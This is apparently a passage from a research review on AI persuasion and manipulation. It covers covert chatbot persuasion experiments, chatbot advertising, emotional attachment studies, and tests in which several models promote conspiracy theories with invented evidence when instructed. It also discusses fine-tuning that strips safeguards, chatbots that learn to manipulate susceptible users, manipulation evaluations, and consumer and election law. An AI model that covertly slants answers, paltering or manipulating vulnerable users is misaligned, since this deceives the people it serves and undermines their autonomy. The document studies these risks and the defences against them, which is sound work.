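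The comparison also exaggerates the difference somewhat, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while some of the hidden arguments were weeks old. If the open conversation lost 60% of its effect in a month, as in the British study, its effect would still be about four times that of the hidden arguments. Among people who had an opening for a UBI conversation in the day before the survey, the adjusted effect of the hidden arguments was 0.14. Those people differ from the rest in how they use the chatbot, so recency may not fully explain the higher figure.

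Some participants seem to have noticed the persuasion. The hidden-persuasion group was slightly more likely than people who had the ordinary chatbot throughout to say that the service was biased or trying to persuade them. They also said they were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it, but they trusted it about as much and sent about as many messages.

The experiment does not show what would happen over several years. The weekly surveys gave no sign that the effect was growing, but people in the hidden-persuasion group averaged only two or three conversations that mentioned UBI, too few to test heavy repetition. Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects on more polarised subjects. UBI was a favourable subject for persuasion because few people have firm views on it and many everyday topics lead to it. Conversations about abortion, for example, made up 0.04% of the total,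 while those about economic problems made up 1.8%.

The service used DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. Both moved opinion on UBI strongly when the researchers tested them in open conversations with other people, so a lack of persuasive ability does not explain the result. But the researchers only changed the chatbot's instructions. A company could also train a model to find more openings and use them better.

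### Advertising in chatbots

Advertisers can pay to reach chatbot users, without needing a hidden instruction. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's advertising programme covers 89 countries and that by the end of August it was earning at a rate of $1 billion a year. Schoon's *ChatGPT is adding new ads* (2026) reports that OpenAI was also testing advertisements that appear while ChatGPT processes a request.

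OpenAI's system chooses advertisements by turning the conversation into search queries and lists of numbers that represent its content, then using these to find possible matches. A specially trained language model also reads the chat and selects candidates. Osmundson (2026) explains in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* that the system infers what a user wants from several turns of the conversation and then runs an auction among advertisers.

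This mostly predicts what someone wants now, not uplift, which is how much an ad would change what they do. A man who asks ChatGPT to compare running shoes might have bought the advertiser's shoes anyway.

OpenAI keeps the selection of advertisements separate from the system that writes ChatGPT's answers. The engineering reason, according to EconoTimes, is that a fault in the advertising service then doesn't delay the reply. The separation also means that winning an ad auction doesn't let an advertiser change the answer. However, OpenAI chose this design and could change it.

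In September 2026, OpenAI began testing Sponsored Agents with some American advertisers. OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* introduces these agents, which chat on an advertiser's behalf with people who click its advertisement. 최 (2026), in *챗GPT 광고, 배너 넘어 '대화형'으로⋯오픈AI, 후원 에이전트 시험*, reports that these conversations carry a clear advertising label and stay separate from ChatGPT's own answers and the user's earlier chats.

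The trial with e-book readers by Salvi and colleagues suggests that the difference between these formats matters a great deal. When the chatbot gave sponsored books better placement but did not try to sell them, about 27% of people chose one, less than half the share who did when it actively promoted them. Advertisements beside an independent answer are more like better placement, while a sponsored agent is more like active promotion. Labels may not reduce the difference much, since even labels combined with a warning had little effect on the readers.

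The comparison with Sponsored Agents is imperfect. People who click on an advertisement know that a company is behind the conversation and have already shown some interest, whereas the readers in the trial had come to choose a free book. Sales figures would be more informative, especially if a company randomly assigned half of the people who clicked to see the agent and sent the rest to an ordinary web page.

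### Chatbots as a source of news

Few conversations with chatbots are about elections. Velez and colleagues cite an analysis by Anthropic of American conversations with its chatbot, Claude, in late September 2026. About 0.51% concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked for a recommendation on how to vote. Politics, public policy and social issues together made up about 5.75%, which is still small but more than ten times the share for elections. People who ask about a policy have also raised the subject themselves.

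NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* describes a test of chatbot answers about the Senate race in Georgia. Republicans had an advantage in answers about the economy. The chatbots repeatedly cited the campaign website of the Democrat, Jon Ossoff, because its pages on the issues were detailed and clearly labelled. A campaign can therefore influence chatbots' answers to voters by improving its website, without cooperation from the companies that run the chatbots.

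Chatbots' answers also change over time. Fortune (2025) reports on a study of 16 million chatbot responses about the 2024 election. After Harris replaced Joe Biden as the Democratic candidate, the chatbots associated Biden less strongly with almost every trait the researchers tested except "incompetent", and Harris gained some of the associations he lost. The shift may simply have followed the news. These results do not show whether the answers changed what readers believed.

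Some experiments test whether slanted answers change people's views. *The "multiple exposure effect" (MEE)* describes one that used a simulated voice assistant modelled on Amazon's Alexa. Participants read short biographies of the two main candidates in Australia's 2019 election, then picked questions from a list for the assistant to answer aloud. For some participants, the answers favoured one candidate. Each exposure to similarly biased content shifted opinions and voting preferences further. But participants had first learned about the candidates in the experiment and heard no opposing content, whereas most voters in a real election have seen much other coverage.

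Velez and colleagues ran a more realistic test before their main experiment. In the third week, they paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which either balanced the benefits and harms or presented social media more favourably. The favourable version shifted attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.101 remained three weeks later. That is about five times the effect of eight weeks of hidden remarks about UBI.

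The social media test suggests that slanting an answer can be much more effective than slipping an argument into a conversation about something else. The user has already chosen the subject, so the chatbot doesn't have to bring it up. As with the pensioner and the railway, the user may have no way of knowing which facts the chatbot left out. But the researchers had again paid people to raise the subject, so the test measures the effect of the slant, not how often users would encounter it.

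Chatbots can also help people judge political messages. Macdonald (2026) describes three experiments in which nearly 2,900 unaffiliated voters under 35 could talk to a chatbot about where the parties stood on the issues they cared about. The researchers found large effects on knowledge. A voter who knows the parties' positions can more easily spot a misleading text about them. Relying more on chatbots for information could therefore strengthen people's defences, provided the answers are fair.

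### Attachment over a month

People who talk to the same chatbot every day may become attached to it, which could affect how much they tell it and whether they take its advice. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) studied this with 3,534 British adults for the UK AI Security Institute in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. Of these adults, 2,028 talked to a model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and the rest talked to it only once.

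The researchers directly changed the model's internal calculations to produce five versions, ranging from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. The warmer ones joked, claimed to have feelings and expressed interest in the user. In the first session, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale than the colder ones, but the gap was down to four points by the twentieth session. Participants never rated the relationship-seeking versions as more helpful overall.

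Attachment did not fade in the same way. People who used the relationship-seeking versions felt about six points sadder when conversations ended, relied on the model somewhat more, and were a little more comfortable telling it personal things. Sadness at the end of conversations grew over the month, mostly in the last week, when people were about to lose access. Their sense that the model understood them declined. Four weeks of use did not discernibly improve their psychological or social health.

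Talking about emotional subjects instead of politics had a larger effect on reliance, a measure that includes acting on the model's advice. Reliance rose by about nine points on average, and the gap widened over the month. The moderately warm version produced the most attachment, since people found the most intense ones off-putting. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was somewhat warm, and that models had been getting warmer since 2023.

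These results matter for persuasion because someone who returns to a chatbot every day gives it the attention that campaigns struggle to get. However, the study did not test whether attached users were easier to persuade, and many of the effects were only a few points. Gausen argues that influence accumulates over repeated contact. The month-long study supports this for some forms of attachment, but the field experiment on UBI did not find that effects on political opinions built up in this way. A direct test would have people use either a warm or a cold chatbot for several months, then have each chatbot argue for the same policy.

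### Whether control of the channel changes the picture

Tadepalli, Simon and Linch all doubt that laboratory results carry over to the world, for somewhat different reasons. Tadepalli calls the experiments "easy-mode persuasion" because participants volunteer their attention and treat the AI as a trustworthy source by default, whereas a door-to-door canvasser first has to keep people from closing the door. Tadepalli also points to the five covert influence operations that OpenAI exposed in its first report. None scored above two on a six-point scale of how far such operations spread, and many used ChatGPT to reply to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

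Simon also sees getting people's attention as the main limit, and cites an estimate that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods. The AI conversation itself costs almost nothing, but reaching people is still expensive, so the total falls by only a quarter to a half.

Linch gives more weight to the apparent lack of real-world effects than to the experiments, and judges AI to be between the median person and the median professional at persuasion in general. Linch defines persuasion broadly, so this judgement could be right even if AI beats debaters in typed arguments.

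Their arguments apply best to outsiders who have to find an audience. A few firms control the chatbots that many people already use to get information, and those firms don't have to pay for attention or persuade anyone to start a conversation. In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Users noticed immediately because the claims were out of place, but a slant in answers about South Africa would have been much harder to spot.

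A small effect that seems negligible to a campaign with a list of phone numbers might matter for a company with tens of millions of users. If a chatbot had 50 million users who voted, a shift of one percentage point would be 500,000 votes, compared with the 190 in the Wisconsin example. But one point is only the estimate from the UBI experiment. Its plausible range runs from 1.6 points in the wrong direction to 3.7 in the right one, which would mean anything from a loss of 800,000 votes to a gain of 1.85 million. Rival chatbots might also push in other directions.

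Velez and colleagues reply that covert persuasion has to appear in what the chatbot says, where outsiders can look for it. A company could have more effect by arguing more openly or on more subjects, but then it would be easier to catch. The company would also risk losing users and influence, since people find a chatbot less persuasive when they think it is biased against their party. But in the experiment by DiGiuseppe and Robison, most of ChatGPT's effect remained after participants were warned of such bias, which suggests that a company caught slanting its answers could still influence the users who stayed.

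The field experiment is the best evidence so far against the fear that companies could quietly change people's political views at will, but it tested remarks inserted into conversations about other things. Slanted answers to questions people would have asked anyway remain the more serious possibility. To test them, researchers would need to run a similar experiment for months, varying which facts a chatbot included in its answers, letting participants use other sources as usual, and not paying them to raise any subject.

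## Technical safeguards against AI manipulation

A company could make its chatbot slant its answers just by instructing it to, unless the model had built-in safeguards against such instructions. Engineers can try to build these in. They can also restrict how a model talks, test it before release, give people software that works on their behalf, or cut off the data used to predict people's choices.

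### Making a model stick to the truth

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine et al., 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then discussed it with a model instructed to argue for or against it. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false.

The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o that had lost nearly all its safeguards through further training. This model raised belief in a conspiracy theory by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when arguing for the theory and lowered belief by 12.1 points when arguing against it, a difference in size that could be due to chance. GPT-4o with its safeguards in place had similar effects (11.9 points up, 12.9 down). When instructed to promote the conspiracy theory, it tried to do so in 97% of conversations.

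People did not seem to sense that the model was misleading them. In the first experiment, they rated its arguments for conspiracies as stronger than its arguments against them, and their trust in AI rose more after the arguments in favor. However, honest arguments produced more of the very large changes, moving 16% of people by 40 points or more, compared with 7% for misleading ones.

In the third experiment, the researchers told GPT-4o to persuade using only accurate and truthful arguments. When it argued for a conspiracy theory, its share of false claims fell from 22.8% to 5.9%, and its effect fell from 11.9 points to 4.6. Its arguments against conspiracy theories worked about as well as before.

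The instruction worked in two ways. In about 15% of the conversations, the model didn't argue for the theory, often because it began by setting out the facts and ended up arguing against it. In the rest, its arguments for the theory had about 64% of their usual effect. If it had argued for the theory in every conversation with that effect, belief would have risen by roughly 7.6 points (0.64 × 11.9). Not arguing for the theory therefore accounts for about three of the 7.3 points that the instruction removed, and weaker arguments account for the rest.

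The remaining effect is harder to eliminate because a model can mislead people with true statements. Costello and colleagues call this paltering, and describe a model that picks out suggestive facts and leaves out the context that would explain them. Even in the most accurate quarter of conversations, ordinary GPT-4o raised belief in the conspiracy by 11.5 points. A filter that checks claims one at a time would let through statements that are true but misleading, including the three facts about the railway.

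A rule requiring AI models to be accurate probably limits manipulation less in politics than it does for conspiracy theories. Someone defending a false theory soon runs short of true facts, but both sides of an argument about housing or taxes have plenty, so a model can stay accurate while presenting only the facts that favor one side. To prevent this, the rule would also have to make the model present the other side's best facts. That would suit a general assistant, but it would make the model useless to a lawyer or a charity with a legitimate case to argue.

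Whoever deploys a model can also delete an instruction from its prompt. The fourth experiment therefore tested the safeguards that companies had built into four leading models. The researchers told each model to argue for or against a theory and allowed it to invent evidence. The table shows the results when the models were told to promote the theory.

| Model | Conversations in which it tried to | Share of claims that were false | Change in belief (points) |
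|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21.4% | 3.6% | −14.0 |

GPT-5.2 mostly ignored its instructions and argued against the conspiracy, which shows that a company can build a capable model that resists this kind of misuse, though the other three companies had not. Of the three models that complied, Claude changed beliefs the most even though it made the fewest false claims, so the number of false claims is a poor measure of how much damage a model could do.

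Participants in this experiment also drafted a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation. Arguments against the theory cut the proportion who would have posted in support of it by 23.9 percentage points. Claude's arguments for the theory raised that proportion by 8.8 points, which could be due to chance. People may be more careful about what they repeat in public than about what they privately believe, although nobody published these posts.

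A safeguard that stops a model from arguing for claims it classifies as false depends on those classifications being correct. Some suspected conspiracies turn out to be real, and a model that relies on last year's expert opinion could talk people out of a suspicion that later proves correct.

These safeguards can also be removed. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) warns that releasing a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, may allow others to remove any safeguards trained into it. The first conspiracy experiment shows that further training can also remove safeguards from GPT-4o, even though OpenAI keeps its weights private. The large British study showed that extra training can also turn a small open model into an effective persuader. Safeguards in the model can therefore protect people who use a careful company's product, but not people contacted by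 a manipulator using a modified model.

### Shorter and slower answers

AI lost its lead over coached debaters when it had to write at human length and speed, so limiting both would target the source of its advantage. But the limit Hackenburg and colleagues imposed reduced the AI's effect on opinion by only about 30%, from nearly 14 points to just under ten. People exchanged about as many messages with the slowed version as with the fast one.

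A campaign could also run thousands of copies of the slowed AI at once, because an AI uses almost no computing power while it waits. A limit on each message would not stop a persuader from coming back the next day, either.

The trial both shortened and slowed the messages, so it can't show which change mattered. The earlier experiment with conspiracy believers gives some reason to doubt that length alone matters, because an AI that used half as many words was not visibly less persuasive. If a delay helps by giving people time to think of objections, a wait without a word limit might be enough. Researchers could test the two changes separately by comparing four groups, with long or short messages and with or without a delay.

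Such a limit would seriously hamper ordinary use. Someone who asks which symptoms to watch for after an operation needs a full answer immediately, and a 51-word reply may leave out the qualifications that make it accurate. A narrower rule could cover only chatbots with a declared persuasive purpose, such as a campaign's texting service or an advertiser's sales agent, but it would miss general assistants with a hidden slant, whose answers look like any other help. Persuaders also have little reason to adopt such a limit voluntarily.

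### Testing models for manipulation

Before a company can decide whether a model needs safeguards, it has to know what the model can do. Gausen describes five ways of testing, from the cheapest to the most demanding:

- Refusal tests ask a model to influence someone improperly and record whether it complies.
- Simulated users, played by another model, hold longer conversations with it.
- Red-teaming has experts try to make the model misbehave.
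- Usage data show what happens in real conversations after release.
- Human trials randomly assign people to different versions of a system and measure how they change.

Refusal tests measure whether a model will try to persuade people, but not whether it would succeed. They are easy to repeat with each new model. According to *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, four models tested in August 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude 4 Opus, nearly always tried to persuade people of controversial or conspiratorial claims when asked. They tried less often on plainly harmful topics. Later GPT and Claude models improved, while Gemini got worse.

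Gausen considers human trials the gold standard because influence depends on the person, the setting and how long the contact lasts, as well as on what the model writes. The best evidence for this view comes from a Google DeepMind paper, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), which reports nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants considered a public policy, divided an imaginary sum between a safe and a risky investment fund, or chose between two invented food supplements.

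A third of the participants read cards that favoured one option. The rest talked to Gemini, which had a hidden goal of promoting one option. In one version, the researchers told it to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt. In the other, they gave it the same goal but told it not to deceive people or invent misinformation. Because the cards were also one-sided, the comparison shows how much a conversation adds to the effect of one-sided text, such as a leaflet.

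In the policy conversations, 30.3% of Gemini's replies contained a manipulative tactic when it was told to use such tactics, compared with 8.8% when it was not. Both versions changed people's views more than the cards did, with no significant difference between the two. A company that counted manipulative phrases would have judged the instructed version more than three times as bad, although the two were about equally effective. The result also suggests that forbidding crude tactics may do little to reduce a model's influence.

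The results varied by subject and country. In the health study, the model without manipulative instructions was worse than the cards at strengthening preferences that people already had. Results for India differed significantly from those for Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, so a company that tests only British volunteers may learn little about its Indian users. The model also gave more manipulative replies to simulated users than to real people, so simulated users are an unreliable replacement for real ones.

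Human trials also have serious limits. Researchers can't ethically cause real harm, so the funds and supplements were fictional and the sums at stake were small. Trials also take far longer than automated tests. Linch thinks AI's ability to persuade is much less well understood than its ability in cybersecurity or mathematics. A sensible compromise is to run automated tests on every version and human trials on major releases, while checking from time to time whether the automated tests predict the trial results.

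### What companies commit to

AI companies publish safety frameworks that state in advance which model abilities would lead them to take extra precautions. Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025. Under the April 2026 version, a model reaches this threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" to a degree that could reasonably result in severe harm. The company calls the threshold exploratory.

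If a model reached the threshold, Google DeepMind would need a written case that its safeguards were adequate before releasing it. The company also recommends protecting such a model against theft by insiders and by well-resourced groups other than governments. It argues against costlier security partly because the harm would develop slowly and society could defend itself. Those defences may include newspapers and online platforms as well as individuals. But a model that could systematically change people's behaviour would already have overcome some of them.

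The threshold covers misuse by outsiders, but not a company that slants its own chatbot or a system that learns to influence people because its training rewards engagement. When deciding whether a release is acceptable, Google DeepMind may also consider whether rivals already offer similar abilities with weaker safeguards. This is reasonable for any one decision, since withholding a model achieves less if people can get the same thing elsewhere. But if every company reasons this way, the least careful one sets the standard for the rest.

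Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) shows how the company applied the threshold. In a trial with 610 people, Gemini 3 Pro influenced beliefs and behaviour more than flashcards did on most measures. In separate tests, it used manipulative tactics more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but was not significantly more effective at changing people's minds. The company concluded that the model was well short of the threshold. Only 421 participants talked to an AI, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate difference between the models.

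Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) devotes about 15 pages to harmful manipulation and includes testing by outside groups. Its chapter on safeguards against misuse has sections on cyberattacks and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, but none on manipulation. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, welcomes parts of the framework's April update but objects that the company still relies on its own judgement, with limited outside accountability.

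The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracked persuasion as a risk alongside cybersecurity, weapons threats and model autonomy. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) removed persuasion from the list. OpenAI now tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. It said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for how models behave, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Fortune (2025) reported that the changes to the framework as a whole divided safety experts.

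The last criterion is the hardest for persuasion to meet, because opinions change gradually and the effects mostly fade. Still, if an election is held before they fade, its result is difficult to undo. OpenAI produced the model that best resisted promoting conspiracies even after the removal, so a company can make a safer model without a formal threshold. But a threshold commits a company to test for a danger and publish something about it, whereas with rules about behaviour, outsiders have to find out for themselves how well the rules work.

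In its Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024, Anthropic acknowledged the risk from highly persuasive models but made no commitments about them, saying the ability was not yet well enough understood. In tests, its Claude models improved on extreme topics but readily promoted conspiracies when the researchers told them to. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) lists harmful manipulation among the abilities the company assesses. The four companies treat the same risk quite differently, so a manipulator can choose the least protected model.

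### Assistants on the user's side

People could also use their own AI assistants to screen incoming messages, summarise them in neutral language, or rebut them. The strongest evidence is for rebuttal, and comes from experiments by Costello and colleagues in which an AI model misled participants. To undo any harm this might have caused, the researchers told participants that they had been misled and used a second AI conversation to correct the false claims. In the first experiment, this lowered participants' belief by 19.2 points, leaving it 5.8 points below where it started. One participant in the second experiment was 49% sure at the start that the government spreads chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour, 99% sure after the misleading conversation, and 10% sure after the correction.

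The correction worked under ideal conditions. It came immediately, the researchers announced the deception, and the second model was told which conversation to correct. A real assistant would first have to detect that something was wrong, perhaps in a story only a few hours old. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) come closer to that situation in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, where they use models against theories that are still developing. The interface that pointed out manipulative tactics as they appeared is also encouraging, because it cut the shift in belief by more than three quarters.

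Screening messages for manipulation is hard because most messages are harmless. Suppose 50 of 1,000 messages are manipulative, and an assistant catches 90% of those but also flags 5% of the harmless ones. It would flag 45 manipulative messages and about 48 harmless ones. More than half of its warnings would be wrong, and people might start to ignore them. If the assistant blocked messages instead of flagging them, its user would not know what she had missed.

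Costello and colleagues warn that software built to detect deception may also miss true but misleading arguments. A summary could help if it added what the sender left out. The resident who receives only three of the 40 facts about the railway can't see the rest, but an assistant could search for them and tell her, for example, that the line would also shorten her trips to hospital. It could do this without deciding whether the sender was manipulating her.

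One objection is that the person now has to trust a second persuader. The correction experiment gives this some support, since the second model moved people further than the first had, and a dishonest assistant could use the same method. The company behind an assistant may sell advertising or have political interests. Senders would also start tailoring their messages to the assistant, much as a detailed campaign website already shaped chatbots' answers about the Georgia Senate race.

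Defenders of such assistants can reply that it is possible to test whether an assistant serves its users. An assistant is a single product that inspectors can examine before millions of people rely on it, whereas unwanted messages can come from anyone. Inspectors could give the assistant equally well-supported messages from rival parties and check whether it treats them alike. They could also measure how well people tell true messages from false ones with and without the assistant, which would show whether it merely makes them suspicious of everything. A regulator could require such tests and forbid payments from senders.

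This reply works better against a general bias than against one that affects only a few users. Chatbots trained on simulated users have learned to manipulate the susceptible 2% and behave properly with everyone else. If an assistant did the same, a test with 50 randomly chosen users would have a 36% chance of including nobody the assistant mistreats (0.98 to the power of 50). With 200 users, the chance falls to about 2%, but only if the testers recruit the kinds of people who are at risk. Someone who uses assistants from two rival companies has some further protection, because both would have to mislead her in the same way.

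### Limiting the data

When prediction depends on records of people's behavior, companies could collect fewer records, delete them sooner, keep them on the user's own device, or separate them from the system that chooses messages. Each of these measures would protect privacy but would probably do less to limit persuasion, because personal information added less than half a point to the effect of political conversations in the large British study.

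Moderate limits on stored data might not make people much harder to predict. Deleting older records would leave the recent ones, which were the most useful for forecasting what the volunteer with the recording glasses would do next. Keeping only demographic facts would leave much of what made the Columbia twins accurate. A chatbot can also learn a good deal from the conversation itself, and limits on stored data don't stop it from asking questions.

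A narrower limit would apply only to records of which messages a person received and how she responded to each. A sender needs these records to estimate uplift, the change in behavior that a message causes, and they reveal more than a list of purchases. A shop could keep a customer's orders to handle refunds but delete the record of which sales pitches worked on her. The limit would also make it harder for charities and health services to learn which reminders get people to donate blood or attend appointments, because they use similar records. They could keep averages and delete the individual histories, but a persuader could also use averages to learn which arguments work on nearly everyone.

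Limits on personal data also make it harder for assistants to protect their users. An assistant with data showing that its user buys things she later regrets when she is tired could warn her, but the same data would be valuable to anyone selling to her. Storing it on her own device, where neither advertisers nor the assistant's maker can read it, would reduce the danger but restrict her to models small enough to run there.

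## What consumer, election and AI law assume and require

Persuaders have little reason to adopt the costlier of these safeguards voluntarily, so whether they do depends largely on what the law requires. Legislators and judges based most consumer and election law on the assumption that people can judge messages for themselves, and newer rules on AI only partly depart from that assumption.

Suppose a furniture shop's chatbot has learned from a customer's messages that she recently separated from her husband and sleeps badly. It predicts that she is most likely to accept an expensive offer just after midnight, so it waits until then and offers her a €900 armchair at 20% off. The armchair is good, the discount is genuine, and everything the chatbot tells her is true.

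### The average consumer in Europe

The EU's main law on sales tactics is the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005. Its test is whether a misleading, aggressive or careless practice would lead the "average consumer" to a decision she would not otherwise have taken. This consumer is "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" (Lewis Silkin, *European court considers cognitive bias when applying average consumer test*, 2024). She is a legal standard, not a statistical average, so a court can decide how she would react without survey evidence.

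Behavioural researchers have long objected that real shoppers are less careful than this. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, responded in November 2024 in a case about the Italian lender Compass Banca. *Who is the average consumer?* (Recent developments in European Consumer Law, 2024) describes the judgment as the court's first detailed account of the concept. Compass had offered people personal loans alongside unrelated insurance policies. The Italian competition authority thought customers might believe they needed the insurance to get the loan, and it wanted Compass to leave seven days between the signing of the two contracts.

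The court accepted that even a reasonably well-informed person can have cognitive biases and that authorities may take these into account, but it did not accept that the risk of bias alone makes a practice unfair. Hinrichs and De Hert (2025) explain in *Case C-646/22 Compass Banca* that someone must "duly establish" that the practice materially distorted the average consumer's behaviour in the particular situation. Luzak (2025) notes in *European “consumer” notion* that, according to the court, a practice is not banned if it would mislead only a very credulous or naive person.

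An authority could not easily call the midnight offer misleading, because nothing in it is false. It might do better to call the offer aggressive, since the directive covers sellers who knowingly exploit a misfortune serious enough to impair a person's judgement. A recent separation could qualify, though ordinary tiredness probably would not. The shop might reply that none of its staff knew about the separation, and it is unclear whether a computer's prediction counts as knowledge.

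Otherwise, the authority would have to prove that the timing distorted the customer's behaviour, and the shop's own records could help. Suppose the shop had tested its system by sending offers at random times, and 4% of customers accepted at noon and 10% at their predicted weakest moment, such as midnight. Six in ten of those who bought at the weakest moment would then not have bought at noon. This measurement of uplift comes close to the proof that the court requires, but it would not settle the case. Some people may buy more at midnight simply because they have time to think about furniture then.

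EU law also gives most online shoppers 14 days to change their minds and return what they bought. This right protects people who regret a purchase, and nobody has to decide whether the seller manipulated them. It does less for people who never realize they would have chosen differently without the seller's influence, or who are put off by the trouble of returning a bulky item.

### The reasonable consumer in the United States

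The FTC uses one test for deception and another for unfairness. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decision. When a seller targets a particular group, such as people with a serious illness, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would react. To call the midnight offer deceptive, the FTC would have to argue that the chatbot misled the customer by not explaining why it had chosen that moment. That would be difficult because few shoppers assume that shops time their offers at random.

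The unfairness test is more promising. Under the FTC Act, a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. The law thus assumes that people can judge for themselves, and leaves them to avoid harm wherever they reasonably can. In a 1980 policy statement, the FTC said it would step in when a seller creates or takes advantage of "an obstacle to the free exercise of consumer decisionmaking".

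The shop would say that the customer could have closed the chat or waited before deciding. The FTC could reply that customers can't avoid a tactic they can't see. The trial with e-book readers supports the FTC's reply, since fewer than a quarter of those who talked to the promoting chatbot reported any bias.

But the FTC would also have to show a substantial injury. It can add up small losses across many customers, so its case need not rest on the sale of one €900 armchair. If the shop offers free returns, though, customers can avoid most of the loss. American federal law gives online shoppers no general right to cancel, since the FTC's three-day cooling-off rule mainly covers sales at people's homes and in temporary locations.

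### More speech as the remedy

American regulators must also respect the First Amendment's protection of free speech. In *Whitney v. California* (1927), Justice Louis Brandeis wrote that where there is time to expose falsehoods through discussion, "the remedy to be applied is more speech, not enforced silence". This remedy works only if listeners hear the reply and can weigh it against the original. In 1976, the Supreme Court placed similar trust in shoppers when it struck down Virginia's ban on advertising prescription drug prices, reasoning that people will recognise their own best interests if they are well enough informed.

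Private conversations with AI make political persuasion harder to answer. When a campaign broadcasts an advertisement, its opponents see it and can respond the next day. A chatbot can make a different argument to each of 10,000 voters, and the campaign's opponents may never learn what it said. If the conversations take place two days before an election, opponents may also have no time to respond. Replies can be very effective when they do reach people. In experiments where a model misled people about a conspiracy theory, a second, corrective conversation left them believing the theory less than they had at the start.

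Governments have more freedom to regulate advertising than political speech, but truthful advertising still has considerable protection. Under *Central Hudson* (1980), a state that restricts it must have a substantial interest, show that the restriction directly advances that interest, and restrict no more speech than necessary. Misleading advertisements get no such protection, so a state's power to restrict true but manipulative messages depends largely on whether a court would treat them as misleading.

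*Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011) is the closest precedent on tailoring. Drug companies were adapting their sales pitches to each doctor, using records of what that doctor prescribed. Vermont prohibited the companies from using the records for marketing unless the doctor consented. The Supreme Court struck down the law 6–3, because "the fear that speech might persuade provides no lawful basis for quieting it".

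A broader privacy law protecting ordinary people might survive under the ruling, because the Vermont case involved doctors, who are experts and hear sales pitches all the time, and because Vermont had let researchers and others use the same records. But a government defending a ban on tailored political messages would need to show that the ban achieved something. The large British study would offer little support, since personal information made so little difference in it.

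The legal scholar David Strauss argued in 1991 that governments may not suppress speech on the grounds that it might persuade people, but that this principle protects only speech that appeals to their reason. On this view, a law could restrict manipulation without restricting persuasion. Helen Norton, another legal scholar, argued in 2021 that the First Amendment allows governments to protect listeners from some kinds of manipulation.

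The Supreme Court has not recognised manipulation as a separate category of unprotected speech, and it protects many lies. In 2012, it struck down a law against falsely claiming to have won military medals. In 2025, a federal judge struck down a California law against deceptive AI-generated election material. A law against campaign chatbots that are truthful but manipulative would probably be harder to defend than either of those laws. The courts have not settled whether a chatbot's output is protected speech, but a campaign that writes the chatbot's instructions has a strong argument that the message is its own.

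### Political advertising in the EU

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/900* (2024) requires each political advertisement to have a notice stating that it is political, who paid for it and whether it was targeted, so that voters are "better placed to make informed choices". The regulation does not restrict what the advertisement may say. This part of the law still relies on people to judge the message and gives them more information to do so.

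The limits on targeting go further, because they apply however well voters can judge. MEMO 98's *[TTPA] Transparency and Targeting of Political Advertising* lists the conditions for using personal data to target political advertisements online:

- The data must come from the person herself.
- She must have consented explicitly and separately to their use for political advertising.
- Nobody may use sensitive data, such as data on ethnicity or political opinions, for profiling.
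- Nobody may use the data of people who are at least a year below voting age.

The EU's political advertising regulation has applied in full since 10 October 2025, and companies that breach its transparency rules can face fines of up to 6% of their annual worldwide turnover. Meta, which called the requirements unworkable in *Ending Political, Electoral and Social Issue Advertising in the EU* (2025), stopped carrying political advertisements in the EU that month. Google also left the market. Meta has enforced its ban inconsistently, and The Irish Times' *Politician advertisements continue on Meta despite ban introduced last year* (2026) found politicians' advertisements still running on Meta's platforms in September 2026.

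*The AfD are the biggest winners of the EU’s political ad regulation* (2026), by Who Targets Me, a group that campaigns for transparent political advertising, argues that the limits on targeting did more harm than good. German parties and other political groups spent about €14 million on advertisements in the three months before the 2025 federal election. The far-right AfD accounted for only 2.75% of the spending on the major platforms, and the Greens spent about ten times as much. When the platforms withdrew from political advertising, mainstream parties therefore lost more than the AfD did, while unpaid posts and influencers carried on as before. These figures don't measure how many votes the missing advertisements would have won.

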